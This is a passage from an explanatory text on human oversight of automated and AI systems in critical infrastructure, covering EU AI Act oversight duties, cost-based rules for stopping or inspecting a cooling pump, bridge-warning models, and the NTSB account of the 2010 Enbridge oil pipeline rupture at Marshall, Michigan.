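The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property. The list does not include oil pipelines. A protection system that trips at a fixed temperature is not AI under the Act, so the high-risk rules cover only part of the arrangement around the cooling pump.

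Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust automatic advice too much. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation. Where relevant, it calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

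According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to critical infrastructure.

A program that recommends inspections is easy to halt in a safe state. With a controller that keeps coolant moving, it may be safe to stop the program but not the pump, so its designers need to provide a simple controller that takes over when someone presses the stop button.

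Voluntary standards go into more detail. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a 2024 international report that discusses placing safety functions that do not use AI around AI-controlled equipment. A specification from the same year covers how people observe an automatic system, take control from it and verify that they can. For the pump, this check could include measuring how long a night operator takes to gain manual control.

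Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment, expects physics-based models in roles important to safety, while a US rule proposed in 2026 for very small reactors anticipates autonomous operation. They find the same pattern in official documents on nuclear power, aviation and space: decisions based on a validated reference, an independent check on each important action, explicit handling of unfamiliar conditions, a human override, and documentation throughout the system's life. They acknowledge that these documents range from proposals to research papers and do not form a single set of binding requirements.

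#### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four ways to combine people and automatic systems:

| Mode | What the person does | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady running |
| In the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring service after a failure |
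| In command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and large-scale failures |

The important boundary is between watching and approving. With a person on the loop, the controller acts unless that person intervenes, while with a person in the loop it must wait for approval. The fast-trip arrangement uses both modes, cutting power automatically but requiring approval to restore it. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise expect one system to combine several modes or switch between them.

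Their choice of mode depends on factors such as risk, complexity and response time, but they do not explain what to do when these factors conflict. If a dangerous failure could occur within seconds, its consequences are a reason to require human approval, but its speed is a reason to let the controller act automatically. Asking whether the system has a safe stopped state helps here, because the answer shows whether an automatic stop would remove the danger or replace it with another.

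The proposal also suggests modes for whole sectors, mainly with robots and monitoring systems in mind. Its default for hospitals is approval before action, which suits surgical robots but would be disastrous for starting the emergency generator. The proposal is conceptual and includes no test of whether operators perform better in one mode than another.

### Does human approval add safety or only delay?

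Human approval can improve safety because people may know things that no sensor records. The maintenance engineer may remember that someone left the bypass valve open yesterday, which would explain the pump's higher speed. Sharma and Pursiainen add that people are better at interpreting unusual contexts and making moral judgements, such as which customers should lose power first.

The argument against approval is that the operator often sees only the software's own evidence. Suppose the estimator proposes 100 pump stops, of which 30 are for real damage and 70 are needless. Three operators might respond as follows:

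| Operator | Needless stops prevented, of 70 | Damaged pumps left running, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects a fifth at random | 14 | 6 |
| Checks each case with a portable flow meter | 60 | 1 |

The first operator adds only delay. The second prevents some needless stops but misses the same proportion of real damage. The third improves the decisions because the meter supplies new information. An hour's delay for each check hardly matters if the damage takes days to cause a failure, but if the pump would fail in twenty minutes, action on all 30 correct warnings would come too late.

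People can also override a correct automatic response. At Three Mile Island, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow because they misunderstood the state of the reactor. The President's Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on during the early stages. Stress makes people more likely to make such errors because it narrows their attention and makes them less tolerant of complexity. However, removing people is not a general solution, because a crisis may also take the software outside the conditions it was designed for.

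An approval step is worth the delay only when the operator has enough time and a separate source of evidence. Otherwise, engineers contribute more by setting the controller's limits beforehand, and operators by deciding whether it is safe to restart. An override that switches off emergency cooling should meet a stricter condition than one that switches it on, such as confirmation from an instrument the operator has not yet used.

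## Choosing whether to continue, reduce load, inspect or stop

Whoever has authority to act on the cooling pump must still choose what to do, and the damage estimate alone is not enough to decide. A 12% chance that the pump is near failure may justify stopping it in one plant and running it in another, depending on how much harm a failure or a stop would do in each.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the pump fails before the next chance to act, *C_F* the cost of a failure and *C_S* the cost of stopping. Running the pump costs *pC_F* on average, so stopping is cheaper when

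$$p\,C_F>C_S,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_S}{C_F}$$

Suppose the next planned shutdown begins tomorrow, and the choice is whether to run the pump for one more day or stop it today. A failure would cost 10,000 and stopping today would cost 300, in any unit of money, so the break-even failure probability is 300 / 10,000, or 0.03. A pump near failure has a 0.2 chance of failing within the day, while a sound or worn pump has none. Stopping therefore has the lower expected cost once the probability that the pump is near failure exceeds 0.03 / 0.2, or 0.15.

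After one high vibration reading, that probability is 0.124. Running the pump then costs 0.124 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 248 on average, slightly less than stopping. After two independent high readings, the probability is 0.48 and running costs 960 on average, so the operator should stop.

The rule assumes that stopping removes the risk. If the plant would then depend on an old spare pump, which could also fail, the benefit of stopping is only the reduction in the chance of failure.

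### What an inspection is worth

At a 0.124 probability that the pump is near failure, continuing and stopping are both expensive, because the operator either risks a failure or pays for a stop that is probably unnecessary. Suppose a quick inspection costs 20 and is always right. The plant then pays for a stop only if the pump is near failure, so the expected total is 20 + 0.124 × 300, or about 57. Excluding the cost of the inspection itself, the expected cost falls from 248 to 37, so the inspection's value of information is 211.

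A more realistic check finds 80% of the pumps that are near failure and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its total cost is

$$20+300\,(0.124\times0.8+0.876\times0.1)+2{,}000\times0.124\times0.2\approx126$$

The middle term is the cost of stopping after a positive result. The last term is the cost of failures among pumps that the check misses, since running a pump near failure for a day costs 2,000 on average.

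| Probability of near failure | Run | Stop | Imperfect check | Perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 300 | 40 | 23 |
| 0.124 | 248 | 300 | 126 | 57 |
| 0.48 | 960 | 300 | 320 | 164 |

An inspection has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the action. When the probability of near failure is 0.48, the imperfect check is a waste of money. Even a clear result lowers the probability only to 0.17, which is above the limit of 0.15, so the operator would stop the pump either way. When the probability is 0.01, a positive result raises it only to 0.07, and the operator would run the pump whatever the result.

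A quick, perfect inspection would still be worthwhile at 0.48, but none is available for this pump. Opening the pump gives a definite answer but requires the stop that the inspection is meant to avoid. The full-speed test comes closest to one, though a few minutes at full speed might break a pump that is near failure.

### Slower inspections, lower risk and reduced load

Each row below changes the options or the figures. Derating costs 60 for the day and lowers the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.08 for a pump near failure.

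| Available besides running and stopping | Best action at 0.124 | Best action at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect check, original figures | Check (126) | Stop (300) |
| Imperfect check, failure chance halved to 0.1 | Check (101) | Check (247) |
| Perfect inspection that takes six hours | Inspect (122) | Stop (300) |
| Derating, without inspection | Derate (159) | Stop (300) |
| Derating during the six-hour inspection | Derate and inspect (97) | Derate and inspect (275) |

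Halving the chance of failure raises the limit for stopping from 0.15 to 0.30. If the probability starts at 0.48, a clear result now brings it below the limit, so the check is again worthwhile.

A slow inspection is riskier because the pump keeps running while the crew works. A pump near failure has about a 5% chance of failing during a six-hour inspection. At 0.48, even a perfect inspection must take less than about three hours to be better than stopping.

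Derating helps most when it gives time for an inspection. By itself it costs 159 at 0.124, more than the imperfect check, because the pump's condition is still unknown at the end of the day. At 0.48, derating costs 25 less than stopping, but that difference is too small to rely on because nobody knows a derated pump's chance of failure that precisely.

### Waiting for more information

The one-day rule leads to the wrong decision if staff reapply it every morning. Suppose the shutdown is ten days away and the probability of near failure is 0.10. Running for the first day costs 200, which is less than the 300 cost of stopping, so staff keep the pump running and make the same choice on each later day. But a pump near failure has an 89% chance of failing within ten days, so running throughout costs 893. Over ten days, without new readings or further wear, the probability above which stopping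 costs less is about 0.034 instead of 0.15.

New readings complicate this, because staff can run the pump today and decide again tomorrow with better information. With two days to go and a probability of 0.124, the choices include:

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Run for both days without a check | 446 |
| Run today, check tomorrow | 357 |
| Stop now | 300 |
| Check now, then run for both days if clear | 165 |

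Running the pump today costs less if a crew can check it tomorrow, but delaying the check by a day more than doubles the cost of the plan that includes it. If no crew can come until tomorrow, the operator should stop the pump.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, usually shortened to POMDP, is the standard mathematical form for such problems. It consists of:

- the possible damage states and the available actions
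- the chance of moving from each state to another under each action
- the chance of each reading in each state
- the cost of each action in each state

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means the decision-maker sees readings instead of the state and must choose based on the belief.

Li and colleagues write the lowest achievable expected cost, *V*, for a bridge that the manager can leave open or close:

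$$V_k(b_k)=\min\Big\{C_{\text{close}}(b_k),\;C_{\text{open}}(b_k)+\gamma\,[1-q(b_k)]\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(b_{k+1})\big]\Big\}$$

The first option is to close the bridge at step *k*, at a cost that depends on the belief *b_k*. The cost of the second option starts with the expected cost of a failure before the next step. The bridge survives with probability 1 − *q*, and the manager then faces the same choice again with an updated belief. The expectation, 𝔼, averages over future readings, and the discount factor *γ* gives later costs less weight. Software solves the equation by working backwards from the last decision.

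The calculation grows quickly with the number of components and possible readings. Neural networks can approximate the answer, but Li and colleagues object that the result is hard to interpret and that a bridge manager may not be able to use it in routine work.

*Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) studies a system that gives no readings between restarts. The controller can let it run, or restart it and see its new state. If running costs rise with time since the last restart, the best rule is simply a time limit. Under further conditions, a worse observed state never lengthens the limit and may shorten it. The power station's standby valve roughly fits this description. If an overhaul leaves it in poorer condition than usual, the next overhaul should come no later than usual. The cooling pump gives readings all the time, so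 a time limit alone would ignore useful evidence.

### Choosing between a cheap test and a detailed one

In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) simulated an inspector who moves among 8 or 16 components, each with a 30% chance of a fault. The inspector loses 0.5 points for each visual check, which is right 70% of the time, and 2 points for each detailed test, which is right 90% of the time. The inspector earns 5 points for identifying a faulty component and 2 for identifying a sound one, but loses 50 for missing a fault and 5 for a false alarm.

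On these figures, the detailed test is the better choice for a single component. Without a test, the inspector should declare the component faulty, for an average of −2 points, because missing a fault loses so many points. Declaring it sound makes sense only if the probability of a fault is below about 11%. A visual check that finds no fault lowers the probability from 30% to just under 16%, so it loses half a point without changing the decision. A clear detailed test lowers the probability to under 5%, and the average score rises to about −1.2, including the points deducted for the test. Following a clear visual check with a second one gives about −1.9 if their errors are independent, which is unlikely when both checks are of the same weld in the same light.

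Planning software can overlook a worthwhile test if it searches only a few steps ahead and the benefit comes later. One remedy is to add a bonus for the expected reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(b)=H(b)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(b')\big],\qquad H(b)=-\sum_x b(x)\ln b(x)$$

*H* is the entropy of the belief, which is zero when one state is certain and largest when all states are equally probable. *b′* is the belief after the test. Designers usually tune the bonus's weight separately for each task. Cooper and Velasquez derive a weight of 1 from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as a single problem of statistical inference.

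| Weight of the bonus | 8 components: correct verdicts | Missed faults per run | Score | 16 components: correct verdicts | Missed faults per run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0% | 0.07 | −17.9 | 78.2% | 0.26 | −46.1 |
| 1 | 87.9% | 0.08 | −20.6 | 86.1% | 0.27 | −45.7 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 0.10 | −22.8 | 91.4% | 0.24 | −43.5 |

Cooper and Velasquez conclude that a bonus weight of 1 gives the best balance of score and accuracy with both 8 and 16 components, but the figures support this only weakly. With 8 components, software without the bonus earned the best score. With 16, a weight of 5 was ahead on both measures, though the difference in score could be due to chance.

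The bonus also made almost no difference to missed faults. It improved accuracy by preventing false alarms, which counted a tenth as much as misses in this simulation. An owner who mainly wants to avoid a failure would gain little from the bonus.

In a simpler diagnosis task, overrating a test's accuracy did more harm than underrating it, because it led the software to make a diagnosis from too little evidence. The theory also assumes that the damage doesn't change during testing. That is reasonable for an hour-long ultrasonic scan of a corroding pipe, but not for a pump that may fail while the crew is setting up the test.

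### A hidden part beside a visible one

Sensors can often monitor one part of a machine well but not another. *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (Zhang, Castro and Gamiz, 2026) models a bearing whose condition is known and a gear whose condition is hidden. A worn bearing lets the shaft run out of line, which damages the gear faster.

In their example, a working gear has a 20% chance of failing in the next period if the bearing is good, 30% if it is degraded and 50% if it has failed. A gear failure here is a hidden loss of function, so the machine may keep running at a higher cost. A signal such as oil debris indicates the gear's condition correctly 80% of the time. If the gear was working at the start of the period and the signal then indicates a failure, Bayes' rule gives these results:

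| Bearing | Probability of gear failure before the signal | After the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 50% |
| Degraded | 30% | 63% |
| Failed | 50% | 80% |

The visible part therefore changes how the same signal should be interpreted. Similarly, a torn inlet strainer would let more sand into the cooling pump, so an analyst who knows about the tear should expect faster wear and assign a higher probability of damage for the same speed command.

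The owner can replace one part, both or neither. Replacing both at once avoids a second set-up charge. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the parts wear, replacing both becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of gear failure as the bearing gets worse. In their simulations, more accurate signals raised the threshold for replacement, because the owner could wait when the next reading was likely to reveal the gear's condition.

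The full solution saved little compared with simpler rules. Across 64 combinations of costs and wear rates, a rule with one fixed limit for the gear was on average 1.9% more expensive than the full solution, and a rule with fixed limits for both parts was 3.3% more expensive. The paper's average of 2.4% for a third rule, which treats the parts as unrelated, is probably wrong. The paper divides the 64 cases into equal halves in six ways, so each division should give the same overall average. Five give about 0.6% for this rule, and in the sixth the results for the second and third rules appear to be swapped.

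Ignoring the link between the parts therefore seems to have made results only about 0.6% worse on average, and at most 2.4% worse. In these cases a worn bearing raised the gear's chance of failure by just 10 percentage points, so a stronger link could matter more.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the wear rates from 200 simulated histories instead of assuming them. The predicted long-run cost was 977 with the estimated rates and 951 with the true ones, a difference of 2.75%. Both figures are predictions, so the difference doesn't show how much an owner would lose by applying a rule based on the estimated rates to the real machine.

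### Putting a price on closing a bridge

In Li and colleagues' model, a warning means closing the bridge. They count the costs of rebuilding, deaths, driving the detour and the time travellers lose on it.

| | Bridge survives | Bridge fails |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Nothing | All four costs |
| Warning and closure | Detour and lost time | Everything except deaths |

They tested the method on a small steel railway bridge in Sweden and a six-lane cable-stayed bridge in China. Their formulas and parameters give the following costs, assuming that the failure would kill 10 people in Sweden and 100 in China, as the parameter list appears to do:

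| Cost in millions of euros | Swedish bridge | Chinese bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | 1.1 | 96 |
| Deaths, at 1.67 million each | 16.7 | 167 |
| Driving the detour for a year | 2.4 | 298 |
| Lost time over the year | 1.9 | 170 |
| Failure without a warning | 22.1 | 730 |
| Closure for a year | 4.3 | 468 |

At each decision the software takes these steps:

1. It draws possible present conditions of the bridge from the belief.
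2. It simulates each one forward, with future loads, readings and updated beliefs, and records the predicted risk at each step and any failure.
3. For each possible warning threshold, it finds when the bridge would have closed in each simulated future and adds up the cost.
4. It picks the threshold with the lowest average cost, and the manager closes the bridge if today's predicted risk is at or above it.

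When new data arrive, the software repeats all of this. One set of simulated futures is enough for every threshold, because the threshold only determines where each future ends. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low. The same effect made the chosen speed schedule for the pump look better than it was.

#### The Swedish bridge

The Swedish bridge lifts to let boats pass, and its sensors recorded each opening. At the 58th recorded opening, a truss member near the counterweight had cracked through its bottom flange and part of its web. For the two strain gauges near the crack, the best thresholds were predicted failure probabilities of 6.20 and 6.17 in 10,000.

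The crack was real, but the method gave no immediate warning over horizons of two further openings or up to a month. It predicted that the risk would cross the threshold in the 24th month. Li and colleagues explain that the damage was not yet severe enough to justify the cost of closure. Setting the cost of a failure high enough would have triggered a warning at once.

That is a defensible answer to a narrow question, since the readings never directly correct the method's estimate of crack depth. But an engineer who knows that a member has cracked through its flange has much stronger evidence than the estimate is based on, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that the bridge was safe to use.

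The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the costs. If closure costs 4.3 million euros and failure 22.1 million, then under the basic rule the bridge would close at a failure probability of about 20%, over 300 times the reported threshold. Li and colleagues do not explain the gap, though some of it may arise because the risk keeps growing after it crosses the threshold.

The thresholds near the crack tightened as damage data arrived, partly because later readings took the place of a forecast. A bridge manager would not have had those readings yet, so the thresholds might have moved later or by a different amount.

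#### The Chinese bridge

In the test in China, the software used past data each month to forecast a year of cable forces, then re-optimised the threshold. Inspectors found the damaged cable's broken wires in the sixth year of monitoring. If that year covers months 61 to 72, they found them 8 to 19 months after the warning in month 53. The predicted risk for the neighbouring cable stayed low for the next 60 months.

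One damaged cable and one undamaged cable are too few to estimate how often the method would miss damage or close the bridge needlessly. Needless closures matter a great deal here because, by Li and colleagues' figures, closing the bridge for a year costs more than rebuilding it and compensating for 100 deaths. They nevertheless write that failure typically costs far more than disruption.

The cost is so high because the model assumes that every closure lasts a year. Closing the bridge for a week to inspect the cables would cost about 9 million euros and, if the inspection were reliable, would be worthwhile once the probability of failure reached roughly 1%. The model leaves out short closures, inspections under traffic and weight limits, which are the kinds of action that did best for the pump.

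### Fixed limits or adaptive thresholds

Li and colleagues also compared their re-optimised threshold with one that they set at the first decision and never changed. The expected cost was 1.29 million euros with the re-optimised threshold and 3.31 million with the fixed one, which would also have triggered a warning at least 50 months later.

Under certain assumptions, re-optimising the threshold at each step provably never has a higher expected cost than keeping any fixed threshold. The old threshold is always one of the candidates, so the software changes it only if another has a lower expected cost. The proof assumes that the models of damage, readings and costs are correct, that the belief about the damage is updated exactly and that the simulation has no error. The costs of the adaptive and fixed thresholds are calculated with the same model, so an error in that model could affect the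 adaptive threshold at every step without showing up when the two costs are compared.

Li and colleagues also did not compare their method with current practice. The fixed limit they used for comparison applies to predicted risk, not to a sensor reading, so it remains unknown how their method compares with an ordinary strain or cable-force alarm.

A single fixed limit on the probability is inefficient for the pump because the right limit depends on the time left before the shutdown. A limit of 0.15 suits the last day. With ten days to go and a probability of 0.10, however, the pump would keep running under that limit at an expected cost of 893, when stopping costs 300. A limit of 0.034 suits the ten-day case, but at the same probability of 0.10 it would mean stopping the pump on the last day, when the expected cost of running is only 200.

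Fixed limits have practical advantages, however. Operators can remember them, engineers can test them, and regulators can check afterwards whether the plant stayed within them. An adaptive threshold can also loosen just when the manager is under most pressure to keep running. If high electricity prices triple the cost of stopping to 900, the calculation correctly raises the limit for the last day from 0.15 to 0.45.

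A plant can use both an adaptive threshold and a fixed limit. The adaptive threshold can determine when to inspect, reduce load or make early repairs, which is where most of the savings are. The protection system enforces the fixed limit, which is set above the adaptive threshold on a measured quantity and should stay the same however expensive a stop becomes.

### Giving deaths and catastrophes extra weight

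A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 10,000. Many people would not accept the two as equal, especially if the larger loss includes deaths. That loss might also bankrupt a small utility, and the people living below a dam never agreed to have their safety decided by average cost.

One alternative multiplies the cost of harm to people by a weight *w*, so that stopping pays when

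$$p\,(C_{\text{property}}+w\,C_{\text{people}})>C_S$$

If 6,000 of the 10,000 loss assigned to a pump failure represents harm to people, and the plant gives that harm a weight of 5, the total rises to 34,000 and the limit for stopping falls from 0.15 to 0.044. At a damage probability of 0.124, the expected loss is then 843 for running, 300 for stopping and 245 for the imperfect check. The check is still the best choice, but its advantage over stopping falls from 174 to 55.

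When Li and colleagues raised the combined cost of rebuilding and deaths relative to the cost of closure, the warning threshold fell steadily and the warning came earlier. The monetary value assigned to a life can therefore affect the alarm as much as the sensor data do, so managers should not leave it hidden in a software setting.

Another alternative is to cap risk regardless of cost. If the plant forbids any day with more than a 1% chance of failure, it cannot run the pump normally at 0.124, where the chance is 2.5%. Derating lowers the chance to 0.99%, just inside the cap, so the plant could derate the pump while a crew inspects it. At 0.48, even a derated pump exceeds the cap and has to stop. A cap is easy to explain, but it allows a 0.99% chance and forbids a 1.01% chance, although no estimator can distinguish them.

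Giving failure extra weight can also cause harm if the calculation ignores the dangers of stopping. The bridge model includes the fuel and time drivers spend on a detour, but not accidents. Diverting 40,000 vehicles a day by 30 kilometres adds 438 million vehicle-kilometres a year. At an assumed rate of five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, the closure would cause about two deaths a year. Stopping a cooling pump can also endanger the equipment it cools. Any extra weight on deaths should apply whether they result from continuing or stopping.

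A risk cap and an expected-cost rule work better together than alone. The cap excludes actions whose risk the public or the regulator will not accept, and the expected-cost rule ranks the remaining actions. The cap needs an exception for cases where stopping is more dangerous than running.

### When people dispute the probabilities

The analyst may give the pump a 5% chance of being near failure, while the maintenance engineer, who has heard it running, gives it 30%. Before arguing about who is right, they can work out which probabilities would change the action. With the original costs, the imperfect check is the cheapest choice if the probability is between about 4% and 41%. Both estimates are in that range, so they can send a crew to do the check without settling the dispute.

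The same test applies to other disputed figures. If the check detects only 60% of the pumps that are near failure, instead of 80%, its total cost at 0.124 rises from 126 to 168, still well below the 248 for running without a check. If the supplier and the maintenance staff disagree about a test's accuracy, the lower figure is the safer assumption, because overrated tests did harm in the simulations by Cooper and Velasquez.

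The dispute matters when the estimates fall on different sides of a limit. Suppose the analyst still estimates 0.05 but the engineer now estimates 0.48. They can calculate each action's *regret* under each estimate, which is how much more the action would cost than the best action if that estimate were right.

| Action | Cost if 0.05 is right | Cost if 0.48 is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
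| Run | 100 | 960 | 660 |
| Check, and follow the result | 81 | 343 | 43 |
| Stop | 300 | 300 | 219 |

The check has the smallest worst-case regret, so it is a sensible compromise even though the engineer would prefer to stop at once. But anyone can shift the result of this method by proposing a more extreme probability, so each estimate should come with the readings, inspection records or failures of similar pumps that support it.

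Sometimes the disagreement is about the damage model itself. The analyst may be assuming steady wear while the engineer suspects a shaft crack that the model doesn't include. They need to look for a measurement that the two explanations predict differently. Averaging their probabilities would not help them choose one, because a check of the pump's capacity can reveal wear but not a crack. In the meantime, they need to run the pump more slowly if that is safe under both explanations.

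At night the operator cannot call a meeting and may have only ten minutes to act. The plant therefore needs a written default for unresolved disputes, chosen in advance by people who know the consequences of being wrong either way. For this pump, the default could be to start the spare, reduce the load on the worn pump and call the maintenance engineer. For cases where there is no spare and the estimates still disagree, the manager has to decide in advance which error to risk.

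Before the crew opens the pump, everyone involved should also write down how likely they think the damage is. One pump can't show whose estimates are better, but after several years of records the plant can check whether the engineer's 30% or the analyst's 5% was closer to the share of opened pumps that had the damage.

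## Responding to an ambiguous alarm

An alarm is ambiguous when damage and something harmless could both have caused it. The people on duty can use the cost rule to compare responses only while they still consider damage possible. In July 2010, staff in a pipeline control centre settled on a harmless explanation seven minutes after an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. They learned of the rupture more than 17 hours later, when an outsider phoned them.

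### The rupture at Marshall

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Enbridge, the pipeline's Canadian owner, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the pipeline's rupture, and its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs the accident almost minute by minute.

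Enbridge had some evidence of the damage. In 2005, an in-pipe inspection tool had detected six crack-like defects in the segment that later burst, including the 51.6-inch one that failed. Enbridge calculated that the pipe was strong enough and left them unrepaired. When the NTSB repeated the calculation, it found that any one of three changes would have put the defect on the list for excavation: allowing for the tool's measurement error, using the pipe's nominal wall thickness, or allowing for the corrosion around the cracks.

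On the evening of Sunday 25 July, an operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown. At 5:58 p.m. the pipe broke, about 0.6 miles beyond the Marshall pumping station. The station stopped automatically and three alarms appeared almost at once, but the operator was stopping the station anyway and did not recognise a rupture. He had 29 years of experience and was requalifying after six months' leave. His mentor was busy with other work.

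The leak-detection software raised a severe alarm at 6:03. It compares the flow and pressure predicted by a computer model with readings from the line, and warns when too much oil is missing. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012) gives the limits as roughly 50 cubic metres missing over 5 minutes, 100 over 20 minutes and 300 over two hours. These are average losses of 600, 300 and 150 cubic metres an hour, so a steady leak of 100 cubic metres an hour might never set off an alarm. The leak at Marshall was large enough to trigger the 5-minute alarm.

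Operators were not trained to interpret the software, so a specialist analyst did it. At 6:05 he blamed the alarm on *column separation*, in which the pressure drops so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap. Pumping in more oil normally closes the gap. A minute later the alarm cleared, because the flow had stopped and there was no longer an imbalance for the software to measure. The operator and his mentor took this as a reason to stop worrying, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

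### Two restarts

The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and received another leak alarm eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. After ten minutes of pumping, the pressure just beyond Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch, and it later reached only 3 or 4, compared with a high of 486 before the rupture. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking oil.

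By 5:00 a.m. he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The shift lead, who supervised the operators, told him to stop. About an hour and a half later, the shift lead on a call to the on-call supervisor quoted enough figures to work out how much oil was missing:

| | Cubic metres | Gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped in since the restart | 1,600 | 423,000 |
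| Received at the far end | 269 | 71,000 |
| Needed to replace oil drained during the shutdown | 632 | 167,000 |
| Unexplained | 699 | 185,000 |

These figures were rough. At 396,000 gallons an hour, the input would have been about 389,000 gallons instead of 423,000, but that would still have left roughly 150,000 unexplained. The shift lead himself said the oil was either packed into the line somewhere or on the ground.

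The supervisor saw two choices: treat the alarms as a leak or try again. The analyst called the alarms false because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor approved another attempt. The line ran for about half an hour from 7:20, and the pressure beyond Marshall never exceeded 4 pounds per square inch.

The day shift's operator doubted the explanation, checked the previous evening's records and found the sudden loss of pressure. At 10:16 a shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought this unnecessary because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and said the control centre could restart the line.

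At 11:17 a worker from a local gas utility called to say that oil was running into a creek. Staff closed the valves on either side of the rupture within about a minute. Deborah Hersman, then the NTSB's chairman, told the board in 2012 that this was 17 hours and 19 minutes after the rupture. Enbridge's emergency plan had allowed eight minutes to recognise a leak and close the valves.

The spill totaled 843,444 gallons. The two restarts accounted for 683,436 gallons, or 81%, and the other 160,000 or so escaped without pumping. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and by mid-2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

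### Why the wrong explanation lasted

A rupture can itself cause column separation, because oil lost through the hole leaves a gap in the pipe. The software would show vapour whether or not a rupture had caused the gap, so staff needed to ask what had caused it. Instead, under the analysts' instructions, column separation was a reason to distrust the software, so a large enough leak could lead staff to dismiss the alarm it had set off.

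Experience made the harmless explanation more believable. The night analyst said that on a typical shift, three of his five calls were due to column separation, but those calls came from all of Enbridge's lines. According to the NTSB's control-room report, Line 6B had no column-separation alarms in the year before July 2009 and three in the year after, all much further downstream. Column separation usually occurs near high points, and the ground around Marshall is nearly flat.

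The software was also misconfigured that night. Staff had closed the valves at the Niles station, upstream of Marshall, to let an inspection tool pass. The pressure sensors that fed the software were behind those valves and no longer measured the pressure in the line. The analyst noticed the error during the first restart and corrected the settings at about the time the line stopped. The error had produced extra signs of column separation, but it can't explain the missing oil or the lack of pressure at Marshall.

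Shift handovers were spoken, and Enbridge required no written record of them. The night operator told investigators that nobody had mentioned the evening's alarms, but the evening operator said he had. Without a record, the investigators couldn't tell who was right. When the night staff later searched the data for a cause, they went back only as far as their own restart at 4:00 a.m.

The analyst also came to lead the team, although nobody had given him that role. According to the NTSB, the supervisor and shift leads deferred to his explanation and his proposal to restart with more pressure. The supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question him.

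### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge had adopted a rule for this situation after a similar accident. In March 1991 another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. The control centre blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. Under the new rule, an operator who could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes had to shut the line, isolate it and keep it shut until someone had found or corrected the cause.

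In 2010 the night shift extended the ten-minute limit by using a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for comment in May. Under the draft, the ten minutes began only after the time needed to refill the line, which the shift lead put at about 20 minutes. The pumps ran until 5:03, past even the draft's limit. That limit expired at 4:34 if counted from the restart, or at 4:54 if counted from 4:24, when staff had already used more than the original ten minutes.

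One operator told the NTSB that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The rule also covered only conditions that staff could not explain, so even a wrong explanation removed the deadline.

Other, stricter instructions required an immediate shutdown after three or more signs of a leak. Staff were to treat a leak as confirmed if more than 10% of the oil was missing, or if the shortage came without a rise in pressure. During the first restart, more than 80% of the oil pumped in did not reach the terminal. A partly drained line would also show a shortage while it refilled, but the pressure should have risen as it did.

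### Nobody had phoned

The regional manager reasoned that someone would see or smell a rupture and report it. The lack of calls was some evidence against a rupture, but its strength depended on how likely a rupture was to prompt a call. Suppose half of all ruptures prompt a call to the pipeline company within 16 hours. If staff initially thought a rupture and a harmless cause equally likely, hearing nothing for 16 hours should have lowered their probability of a rupture from 50% to 33%.

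People had been calling 911 about a smell of gas or oil since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched with a gas detector that was unlikely to detect oil unless it was very close to it. After they found nothing, the dispatcher told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. Nobody in the control centre called the dispatcher to ask about any reports.

### A procedure for the next alarm

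This section lists eight steps for handling an ambiguous alarm, inferred from the NTSB's findings on the accident. Neither the NTSB nor Enbridge has published them as a procedure in this form.

1. Move to the safer state. For an oil pipeline this usually means stopping the pumps and closing the valves. Engineers have to decide in advance what it means for other equipment.
2. Write down the rival explanations. The list must include the most dangerous one that fits the readings.
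3. Ask what each explanation predicts, and look for a reading on which they disagree.
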